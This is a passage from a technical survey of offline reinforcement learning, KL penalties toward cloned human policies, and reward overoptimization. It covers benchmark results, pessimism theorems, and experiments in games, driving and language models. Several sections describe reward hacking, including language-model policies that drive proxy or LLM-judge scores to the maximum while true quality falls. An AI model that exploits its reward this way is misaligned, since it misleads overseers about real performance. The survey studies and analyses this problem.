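where D is a distance between the two policies' choices in situation s. Designers can also subtract the penalty inside the value function, so that the agent takes account of how far it will stray later. With KL as the distance, this is the objective used in RLHF with a learned value in place of the reward. Wu and colleagues also tried two other distances and saw no consistent advantage for any of them, according to *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

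Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the idea to a change in one line of code. Their method, TD3+BC, maximizes

λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where π(s) is the agent's action and a is the recorded one. If Q rises by 3 for each unit of the action, the agent ends up 1.5λ away from the recorded action, whether or not that rise is real.

Conservative Q-learning, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changes the value estimates rather than the policy. It adds the following term to the usual training error:

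α × (average Q under the new policy − average Q under the base policy).

Minimizing this term lowers the values of actions the new policy favors and raises those of recorded actions. For a single decision with plenty of data, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = r(a) − α × (p(a)/b(a) − 1),

where r(a) is the average recorded reward. An action that the policy takes five times as often as people do loses 4α. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the deduction is α times the chi-squared divergence, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. The method therefore works like a chi-squared penalty on actions, though not on occupancy measures. Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is very unlikely to exceed its true value.

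*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) avoids asking for the value of an untried action at all. Implicit Q-learning fits a second function, V(s), using recorded actions only. It minimizes the average of

|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s),

and 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best recorded action. For example, if half the recorded actions are worth 0 and half are worth 10, V is 5 at τ = 0.5 and 9 at τ = 0.9. Q then trains toward the recorded reward plus γ × V(next situation), which involves no untried action.

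The final policy is trained to imitate the recordings, with each recorded action weighted by exp((Q − V)/β). *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025), which sets out these training objectives, describes the weighting as a way to adjust between copying the recordings and always taking the highest-valued action. A network that fit the weights exactly would learn the policy that maximizes expected Q minus a KL penalty for departing from the recorded behavior.

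### Benchmark results

D4RL is a widely used benchmark of recorded behavior, mostly from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches random behavior, and 100 matches expert behavior. The table gives average scores on the Hopper task from *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). ReBRAC is a refined version of TD3+BC.

| Source of the recordings | Cloning | TD3+BC | Implicit Q-learning | Conservative Q-learning | ReBRAC |
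|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half-trained agent | 52.9 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| That agent's training history | 18.1 | 59.4 | 82.4 | 95.0 | 87.4 |
| A half-trained agent and an expert | 52.5 | 78.2 | 98.5 | 105.4 | 98.7 |

Offline reinforcement learning methods gain most when the recordings mix good and bad behavior, because the value function can distinguish the two. When one mediocre agent made all the recordings, staying close to its behavior leaves little room for improvement.

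The approach is still competitive. Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026), in *ReBRAC-v2*, compared methods on 50 tasks from OGBench, a newer benchmark. Their method averaged 74.8, compared with 52.3 for the strongest competitor, 31.0 for the original ReBRAC, 23.4 for implicit Q-learning and 2.8 for cloning. It uses larger networks and many refinements, but it still maximizes a learned value minus a penalty for departing from recorded actions. When they dropped the part of the penalty that measures plain distance from the recorded action, the average on six tasks fell from 63.7 to 18.7, even after they retuned the rest.

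ReBRAC-v2 scored only 8.3 in the Cube Double category. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) reports scores between 25 and 97 on four of the category's five tasks, though it uses the best checkpoint from each run.

These scores are higher than a hospital could expect from its records. Tarasov and Katzschmann tried about 600 configurations and chose among them by running the policies in the simulator, which a truly offline user cannot do. Fujimoto and Gu also found that offline policies with good averages could do very badly in individual episodes. These benchmarks label the recordings with the true reward, so the results don't show what happens when the reward is wrong.

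### What pessimism guarantees

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyzed a simple form of caution in which the agent subtracts a margin for uncertainty from every value estimate. Suppose rewards vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Action A has a true average reward of 1 and appears 100 times in the recordings, while action B has a true average of 0 and appears once. An agent that only compares averages would choose B about 16 percent of the time, because B's single recorded reward exceeds A's average that often.

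A pessimistic agent subtracts a margin Γ from each estimate, where Γ is large enough that the true value is very probably within Γ of the estimate. With Γ = 2/√(number of recordings), the margins are 0.2 for A and 2 for B. If A's average reward is 1 and B's only reward is 1.5, the agent compares 0.8 with −0.5 and chooses A.

A short argument shows what this achieves. As long as the margins hold,

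- the true value of the chosen action is at least its estimate minus its margin,
- which is at least the best action's estimate minus that action's margin, because the agent chose the highest such figure,
- which is at least the best action's true value minus twice that action's margin.

The agent therefore loses at most 2Γ, where Γ is the margin of the best action. The margins of bad actions drop out, so it doesn't matter how poorly the recordings cover them. The theorem extends this to episodes with many steps:

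shortfall ≤ 2 × Σ (average Γ at each step along the best policy's path).

The recordings need to cover only what the best policy would do. If they do, and rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in that linear setting. If people never do what the best policy would do, the margins along its path stay large, so the theorem guarantees little.

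### Too little data or a wrong reward

The theorem assumes that the recorded rewards come from the true reward function. If they come from a proxy, the proof still works, but it guarantees a policy that does nearly as well as possible as measured by the proxy. Offline methods address coverage error, which comes from having too little data about an action. Reward error is a different problem, since an action can have plenty of data and still be scored wrongly.

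Writers sometimes call both problems reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term when an offline policy chooses an action the data doesn't support because the value function overrates it. More recordings of that action would correct the estimate, but the boat's estimate that circling the lagoon earns more points than racing is already accurate, so more recordings would not correct the boat's behavior.

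More data can even make a wrong reward more dangerous. In the complaints example, the staff close everything unread on one day in 1,000, which scores 500. Suppose daily counts have a standard deviation of 50, so an action's margin is 100 divided by the square root of the number of times it was recorded. With 100 recorded days, there is a 90 percent chance that closing everything unread never appears, in which case a pessimistic agent avoids it. With 10,000 days, it appears about ten times, so its margin is about 32 and its pessimistic score is about 468. That is far above the score of any other action, so the agent chooses it every day.

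A penalty on distance from the staff's behavior does not fade as records accumulate, because it depends on how often the staff take each action. How much it helps depends on α. The table gives the policy that maximizes the proxy minus α times chi-squared, which conservative Q-learning would ideally find with unlimited data.

| α | Chance of closing everything unread |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 21% |
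| 0.1 | 100% |

Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed to keep value estimates below the true values decreases as the data grow, and that with unlimited data it can be extremely small. Lowering α accordingly is sensible if the rewards are right. But if the reward is a faulty proxy, doing so removes the only protection against the fault.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Some experiments nevertheless found offline agents far less sensitive to the reward than the theory suggests. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many on wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random, or the true reward with its sign reversed.

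The table shows Hopper scores for four algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are proven to be pessimistic in the required sense. Li and colleagues cut the robot's falls out of the recordings with wrong rewards, so the true-reward column also comes from recordings without falls.

| Recordings | Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half-trained agent | ATAC | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
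| | PSPI | 87.2 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| | Implicit Q-learning | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| | Conservative Q-learning | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| That agent's training history | ATAC | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| | PSPI | 99.1 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| | Implicit Q-learning | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| | Conservative Q-learning | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

On the half-trained agent's recordings, cloning scored 53.3, while ATAC scored 91.5 with a reward that penalized moving forward and staying upright. ATAC kept the robot upright for 998 of 1,000 steps on average. Implicit and conservative Q-learning scored low on the training history, but both did about as badly with the true reward once the falls were gone, so their low scores are not evidence of sensitivity to the reward.

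Li and colleagues attribute the good results to what they call a survival instinct. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst about anything outside the recordings, so it avoids actions that would eventually lead there. In effect, it maximizes whatever reward it has, subject to staying within the recorded situations for as long as possible. Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls. With the falls removed, the only way to stay within the data is to stay upright, and in these recordings the robots that stayed up longest had also traveled farthest.

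The theorem requires the data to have a "positive bias": among policies that stay within the data, any that nearly maximizes the wrong reward also does nearly as well as possible by the true reward. If the data also cover the best policy and the agent is pessimistic enough, the agent does well by the true reward and rarely leaves the data. The data have this bias if the best policy made all the recordings, or if longer recordings come closer to the best result. Offline learning can therefore succeed if either the reward is right or the data have this bias.

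These experiments probably overstate how well pessimism would protect a designer with a faulty reward. Li and colleagues used the true score to tune the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward. Their wrong rewards were also unlike typical proxies, because a zero or random reward doesn't draw the agent toward any particular behavior the way a hackable proxy does.

### When the recordings already contain the exploit

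The training history in the table comes from many versions of the agent, so a policy can stay close to that data in many ways. The reward determines which one ATAC learns, and its score fell from 99.4 with the true reward to 48.1 with the reversed one.

HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, gives a clearer case because every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so no behavior survives longer than another. Trained on a mix of recordings from an expert and a mediocre agent, conservative Q-learning scored 75.2 with the true reward, 81.2 with a zero reward and 42.4 with the reversed reward. Trained on the mediocre agent's recordings alone, it scored 42.7 with the reversed reward. The reversed reward apparently led it to imitate the mediocre agent while staying entirely within the data.

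Survival can also favor an exploit, such as circling the lagoon in the boat race. If the recordings stop at the finish line, a boat that finishes the race will soon run out of recorded situations, while one that keeps circling can stay within them indefinitely. Designers can avoid this by marking the finish as a state in which the agent may remain forever. Li and colleagues did this for 15 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, ending each recording at success and marking that state as final. ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards then generally did as well as cloning or better. The original tasks have no such mark, and Li and colleagues say their recordings would not generally have had the bias.

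Removing bad behavior from the data is a more direct remedy. Li and colleagues proved that if the recordings contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a pessimistic agent will very probably visit only safe states. They tested this on 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks by deleting every step that had a safety cost. ATAC still exceeded the cost limit in seven of the tasks, reaching almost six times the limit in the worst case, though specialized safety methods also did poorly on several of these tasks.

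Filtering also requires someone to recognize the bad steps. A company could delete the days on which staff closed everything unread, but only if it already knew this was a problem. Text from the web is a harder case because it is extremely varied. Li and colleagues warn that broader data can make agents more sensitive to a faulty reward, contrary to the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible. They add that an agent may reproduce social biases in its data, which a corrected reward would not easily remove.

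### From offline to online training

Developers often use offline training only as a first stage, and its caution may not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) tested language models trained first offline with direct preference optimization and then online against a proxy reward. A measure of the damage from reward hacking in the online stage was 31.1 after the least conservative offline training, 43.0 after a middle setting and 145.8 after the most conservative.

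The proposed explanation is that strong conservatism made the model's answers less varied and pushed them away from the kind the reward model had learned to judge, which made the reward model's errors easier to exploit. Three settings are weak evidence of a general trend, since three different numbers in random order have a one-in-six chance of increasing. But the jump at the most conservative setting is large enough that developers should not assume a cautious first stage makes later training safer. Developers can also use a cloned policy as an anchor throughout later training, so that the constraint still applies while the agent optimizes the proxy.

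## What have policies cloned from people achieved as anchors in games, driving and control?

To use a cloned policy as an anchor, developers freeze it and penalize a second policy for departing from it during reinforcement learning. They often start the second policy as a copy of the clone too, so that it begins close to human behavior, but copying alone doesn't keep it there. With the penalty, even a policy that starts with random behavior can end up driving or playing much as people do.

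### Skills that disappear before they pay off

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build bases and armies in real time. A game takes thousands of actions, and DeepMind's agent, AlphaStar, got a reward only at the end, for winning. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first cloned human play from 971,000 recorded games, then trained copies of the clone by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original. The clone ranked above 84 percent of human players and the final agent above 99.8 percent.

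They also tested each use of human data separately, on one map and with one pairing of sides. The table gives Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty toward the clone | 1,400 |
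| The same, with extra rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Training that started from the clone scored only 84 points higher than the clone alone. Adding the penalty raised the score by another 380 points, enough to win about 90 percent of games against the agent trained without it. Vinyals and colleagues attribute the benefit to exploration. An agent that has mastered ground units will lose games when it first tries aircraft, so ordinary training soon discourages it from trying them. The penalty keeps human strategies in use long enough for the agent to learn to play them well.

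OpenAI's Minecraft agent shows what can happen without the penalty. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) cloned human play from about 70,000 hours of online video, using a second model to infer the players' key presses and mouse movements. They fine-tuned the clone on videos of early play, then rewarded it for collecting the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. The agent had ten minutes to make the pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20.

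With a KL penalty, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Human players with the same goal made them 57 and 12 percent of the time. Without the penalty, progress stopped after 100,000 of the 1.3 million episodes, and the agent collected only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It had probably lost the later skills while it was still learning to chop wood. Each result comes from a single training run, though the run without the penalty used the best of five learning rates.

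Baker and colleagues intended the anchor to be temporary. They reduced the penalty's weight by 0.05 percent after each round of training so that the agent could eventually maximize its reward "regardless of how different its behavior has to be". Their published settings imply roughly 57,000 rounds, so the weight would have fallen to about 6 percent of its starting value a tenth of the way through training and to practically zero by the end.

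### Strength and likeness to people

In a game with partners, an agent can play skillfully and still do badly because the other players don't understand its conventions. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's help. In the "no-press" version, they can't send messages, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes DORA, an agent trained without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version but played the seven-player game poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

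Starting from a human policy doesn't solve this. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) cloned a policy from more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further against copies of itself. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that cooperation then broke down. They also tested how well trained agents predict human moves. DORA's first choice matched the human move 29.1 percent of the time, and a related agent that had started from a human policy reached only 37.8 percent.

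Their own method, piKL, keeps the anchor in place while the agent plans each turn:

1. A clone of human players proposes up to 30 likely moves for each player.
2. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates how good each combination of moves is for each player.
3. The program repeatedly adjusts every player's probabilities toward moves that do well against the others, minus λ times the KL divergence from the clone.

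Over many repetitions, each player's probabilities take the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with λ in place of β and a move's average value in place of its reward. Jacob and colleagues proved that the average policy's KL divergence from the clone ends up at most D/λ, where D is the highest possible reward. If D = 1, λ = 0.1 limits the divergence to 10 nats per turn, but λ = 0.001 allows 1,000 nats, which is practically no limit.

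With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, the agent was much stronger but less human-like. It still scored about 5 percent higher than the same search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6 percent better. In a mixed pool of eight agents, it scored 32.9 percent, while the best rival without a penalty scored 31.3 percent. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

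In chess and Go, a little optimization made the clone play more like people. The search programs for these games have a setting that controls how closely they follow the clone, and it acts much like a KL penalty. The table shows how often the program's first choice matched the human move.

| Game | Clone alone | Setting 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 (loosest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, strong amateurs | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
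| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

People look ahead when they play, and a clone that predicts their moves without searching misses some of this. A short search adds that lookahead, but a search that follows the clone too loosely finds moves that people would overlook. The gains in prediction are small, but they show that the clone isn't always the policy closest to real people. The programs that searched while anchored to the clone also won more than 85 percent of their games against it.

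Anchored agents can also drift if their designers keep updating the anchor. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which applies piKL to the cooperative card game Hanabi, avoids this by always using the original human clone. Language model developers who replace their reference policy during training lose this protection.

### Driving among recorded people

Self-play has the same weakness in driving. An agent whose only goal is to reach its destination has no reason to prefer one side of the road, and if every other driver is a copy of itself, it can learn to pass other cars much more closely than people would tolerate.

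Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a clone on 30 minutes of driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic scenes. They trained agents by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and a small KL penalty for deviating from the clone. To test the agents alongside human driving, they put one at a time into 10,000 new scenes where every other car repeated its recorded movements.

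With the anchor, the share of agents that collided fell from 8.9 to 6.4 percent when they drove among copies of themselves, and from 27.3 to 14.65 percent when they drove among recorded people. Among recorded people, the anchored agents also reached their destination more often, 76.3 percent of the time compared with 67.4 percent without the anchor. The clone collided about as rarely as the anchored agents but reached its destination only 44 percent of the time.

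A follow-up, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), used far more simulated driving, training agents for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years. It subtracted 1 from the reward whenever an agent collided or left the road. The agents started from random behavior, so the penalty for departing from the cloned policy was their only source of human driving habits. The table shows how they did among recorded people. A trip succeeds if the agent arrives without colliding or leaving the road.

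| Human data in the anchor | Clone's successful trips | Agent's successful trips | All collisions | Collisions the agent caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 24.2% | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 37.1% | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 53.8% | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 66.6% | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

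With 30 minutes of data, the anchor cut the number of collisions the agent caused by two thirds. The share of successful trips hardly changed, because the agent left the road more often. The remaining collisions were also milder. Without an anchor, 23.3 percent of collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which serious injury becomes much more likely. With an anchor, 2.0 percent did. That is about one such collision in the whole test, compared with 40 or 50 without an anchor.

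More human-like driving was not always safer. The researchers compared their agents with a model trained by imitation and further fine-tuning on the full dataset of 52 days of driving. That model scored 0.755 on a standard measure of realism, compared with 0.725 for the anchored agents and 0.680 for the agents without an anchor. But it caused collisions in 1.6 percent of scenes and completed only 65 percent of its trips.

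All these tests were simulated, with recorded drivers who could not brake or swerve when an agent did something unexpected. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored agents caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 percent of cases. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would hold on real roads.

Other driving researchers use larger anchors. *SPACeR* (2025) penalizes KL divergence from a large pretrained model of human driving, because agents trained only to arrive safely may accelerate unnaturally or turn very sharply. That model learned from all 500,000 scenes in the Waymo training set. The results with 30 minutes of data suggest that an anchor can need much less data when simulated practice is plentiful.

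### Were the rewards wrong?

In StarCraft, chess and Diplomacy, the reward is the result of the game, which is what the designers want, so an anchored agent that wins more has done better at the intended goal. Experiments in these games are good evidence that an anchor helps agents learn and makes them easier to predict and work with, but they can't show whether an anchor stops an agent from exploiting a faulty score.

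AlphaStar's interface let it select units anywhere on the map and aim more accurately than people can at places outside its current view. In the Methods section of their paper, Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent did not seem to exploit these advantages, and they credit its human starting point and anchor. They did not test this explanation by removing the anchor.

The Minecraft reward was easier to exploit because it was given for intermediate steps, like the reward for hitting targets in the boat race. Baker and colleagues addressed this by limiting the reward itself. For example, they rewarded at most 20 planks and one crafting table, so the agent could not keep collecting reward by making planks forever. These limits still applied after the KL penalty had faded.

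The driving experiments come closest to testing anchors with a wrong reward. The reward left out lanes, safe distances and giving way, and it favored haste, because each step of a tenth of a second cut the reward for arriving by 1 percent. Agents finished in 38 steps on average without an anchor and in 64 with one. Arriving at step 38 earns about 30 percent more than arriving at step 64, so the anchored agents gave up some reward to drive at a more human speed.

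That is protection against a flaw in the reward, but the flaw was mild. None of these projects gave an anchored agent the chance to earn a huge reward by doing something absurd. Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic and glucose experiments are better evidence of whether anchoring works in that situation. Cornelisse and Vinitsky say it is unclear whether a KL penalty can make up for what a reward leaves out.

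The direction of the penalty is another reason for doubt. The Minecraft agent and both sets of driving agents used KL(clone‖agent), which hardly penalizes an agent for adding behavior that people never show. Jacob and colleagues, whose search methods used both directions, did not find the choice critical. But they were rewarding agents for winning games, and the direction matters much more when a rare, inhuman action earns a large reward.

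### Faults in the anchor

An anchor also preserves people's bad habits and sometimes exaggerates them. Minecraft players are idle 35 percent of the time, perhaps because they are waiting or have stepped away. Early clones were often idle more than 95 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues largely fixed this by deleting idle moments from the training data.

In the earlier driving experiment, simulated cars following the recorded actions left the road more than 12 percent of the time, partly because of errors in the recordings. The anchored agents left the road in 2 to 4 percent of cases in the scenes they trained on, but this rate rose as the anchoring penalty grew stronger. In the later experiment, agents with any anchor left the road about twice as often as those without one, and anchoring to the poor clone made from ten minutes of data raised the total number of collisions.

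Reinforcement learning can correct a fault in the cloned policy only if that fault lowers the reward. Leaving the road lowered the reward, so training discouraged it. If the demonstrators had followed other cars too closely without colliding, nothing in the reward would have discouraged the agents from doing the same. An anchor is most useful for behavior the reward doesn't cover, but reinforcement learning can't correct the anchor's faults in that behavior.

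The choice of demonstrators is therefore important. Both driving teams copied only the car that carried the recording equipment, which in the later experiment had an expert human driver. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that a clone trained on other cars in the scenes collided more than twice as often, though the recordings of those cars were also less accurate. Even good demonstrators may have habits that suit only one place. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to adapt driving policies to cities with no local recordings.

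### Clones that are too sure of themselves

A clone can also mislead an agent in situations that its demonstrators never met. An ideal Bayesian imitator spreads its probability widely there, but neural networks often concentrate it narrowly. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied robot policies that describe each action by a bell curve, centered on the predicted action, whose width represents the clone's uncertainty. The curve became extremely narrow away from the demonstrations, which means the clone was most certain in unfamiliar situations.

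This can make the KL penalty explode. If the agent's curve has center m and standard deviation s, and the clone's has center m₀ and standard deviation s₀, then

KL(agent‖clone) = ln(s₀/s) + (s² + (m − m₀)²)/(2s₀²) − 1/2.

Suppose the agent's standard deviation, s, is 0.1 and its mean action is 0.3 away from the clone's. If the clone's standard deviation is also 0.1, the KL penalty for that step is 4.5 nats. If the clone's standard deviation shrinks to 0.01, the penalty rises to about 497 nats, and the agent has to copy what may be a bad guess. Computing the KL divergence in the other direction, as the driving agents do, would reduce the penalty to 6.3 nats but still pull the agent toward the guess.

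To test the effect of narrowness alone, Rudner and colleagues varied the width of the clones' probability curves while keeping the predicted actions the same. As the curves got narrower, the penalty and the training updates grew, and learning slowed or failed. Neither setting a minimum width nor averaging several networks solved the problem.

The researchers replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts by comparing a new situation with the recorded ones. Its curve of likely actions widens as the new situation becomes less like the recordings. In one test, a simulated five-fingered hand had to learn to unlatch and open a door using 25 demonstrations. The new method reached a 90 percent success rate within 100,000 steps, while the previous best method needed four times as many steps. When the researchers kept the predicted actions the same and changed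 only the widths, agents anchored to the Gaussian process succeeded almost every time, while those given widths from neural networks never succeeded more than 20 percent of the time.

A Gaussian process is practical only for fairly small datasets. With 15,000 recorded steps, each round of training took almost four times as long as with a neural network. Using one also does more for learning than for safety. The curve is wide where there are no human examples, which weakens the penalty and leaves the agent freest to experiment there. Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator would ask for help in those situations.

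## Does reward hacking still occur in language models held near their reference?

Reward hacking still occurs in language models trained with a KL penalty. The model may have found a hack while its KL divergence from the reference was still small, in which case closeness gives too little protection. Or the penalty may have been too weak to keep the model near its reference, in which case the experiment did not test whether closeness prevents hacking. Many papers report only the penalty's weight, β, and not how far the model moved, so readers often can't tell which happened.

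### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization takes many judgments of the true reward, which are expensive to collect from people. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead collected them from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. They usually started from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations.

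They expressed distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and fitted a curve to the gold reward for each method:

- best-of-n: gain = d × (A − B × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (A − B × ln d)

A and B are constants that differ between the two methods and between reward models. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = A/(2B) and loses its whole gain at twice that value, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the base policy, where its slope would be infinite.

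Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results well for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A base policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

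The best-of-n runs are good evidence that overoptimization occurs at a limited distance from the reference model. Their KL divergence, which can be calculated from n, never exceeded about 10 nats, the smaller budget in the silent-teacher experiment. Ten nats is still a moderate distance, since best-of-60,000 can make an answer almost 60,000 times as likely as it is under the reference model.

### A penalty that works like stopping early

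Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then tried several penalty weights with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, as measured by KL divergence. A heavier penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have. At any given distance, the penalty raised only the proxy reward, which widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

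A penalty can still prevent overoptimization if it stops the policy near the point where the true reward peaks. But finding that point requires some measure of the true reward, and a developer who has one could stop training there without using a penalty.

Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by the gold reward they achieve at the same KL divergence, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the log of n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in steps, each starting from the last, and without a penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

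Some of that movement may be unrelated to the reward. Suppose the base policy writes "gray" and "grey" equally often, and training settles on "gray". Each occurrence adds 0.69 nats, so twenty such choices in an answer add about 14 nats without changing its quality. Conversely, Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-aimed change could alter behavior greatly within a small KL budget. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

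### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. If w is the preferred answer in a pair and l the rejected one, they minimize the average of g(x), where

x = β × ln(p(w)/b(w)) − β × ln(p(l)/b(l)).

The methods differ in the function g. Direct preference optimization uses ln(1 + e⁻ˣ), IPO uses (x − 1)², and SLiC uses the larger of 1 − x and 0.

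Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested all three on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β and measured each model's KL divergence. Their gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a human. For all three, this win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Many runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

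The decline came mostly at larger distances from the reference, so these results favor a tight KL budget. Setting β is a poor substitute for that budget, because the smallest model moved much farther from its reference than the larger models at the same settings. Models trained with IPO generally stayed closer to their references than those trained with the other two methods, and the largest IPO model showed little or no overoptimization.

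The training formula allows a lot of drift because it depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. Suppose the base policy gives each answer in a pair a probability of 2 percent. Training could raise the preferred answer to 20 percent and leave the rejected one at 2 percent, or it could lower the preferred answer to 1 percent and the rejected one to 0.1 percent. Both results score equally under the formula, but the second moves 2.9 percentage points of probability to answers that nobody has compared. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the overoptimization to this kind of freedom.

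Surprisingly, an answer's length best predicted the change in its probability in small models and under small KL budgets. Training under a tight KL limit may favor whatever feature is easiest to learn, even one that people care little about.

### Two tests with LLM judges

Developers increasingly use another language model as the judge when no automatic checker exists. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that served as the gold reward. Judges that gave a score without reasoning first all led to severe reward hacking. Policies trained against these judges received rising scores from them, in most cases reaching the maximum of 9, while their gold scores eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

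The researchers then tested whether a KL penalty would help. They trained Llama 3.1 8B against their largest judge of this kind (14 billion parameters), with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five runs hacked the reward in a similar way. Liu and colleagues don't report KL divergences for this test, so we can't tell whether the models stayed close to the original while hacking.

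A rough calculation suggests that even the heaviest penalty allowed a lot of movement. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's average. A penalty weight of 0.1 therefore subtracts about a tenth of a standard deviation per nat. If the judge's scores followed a bell curve with no maximum, the best policy with that weight would be 50 nats from the original. With a weight of 0.001, it would be 500,000 nats away. The judge's maximum score of 9 would end the gains sooner, but as a group's answers become more alike, dividing by their shrinking standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences and makes the penalty relatively weaker.

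*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school math. In one version, a program checked the answers. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters judged them after being given the correct answer. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives accuracy on test problems. Gradient regularization, the researchers' own method, does not limit distance from the reference model.

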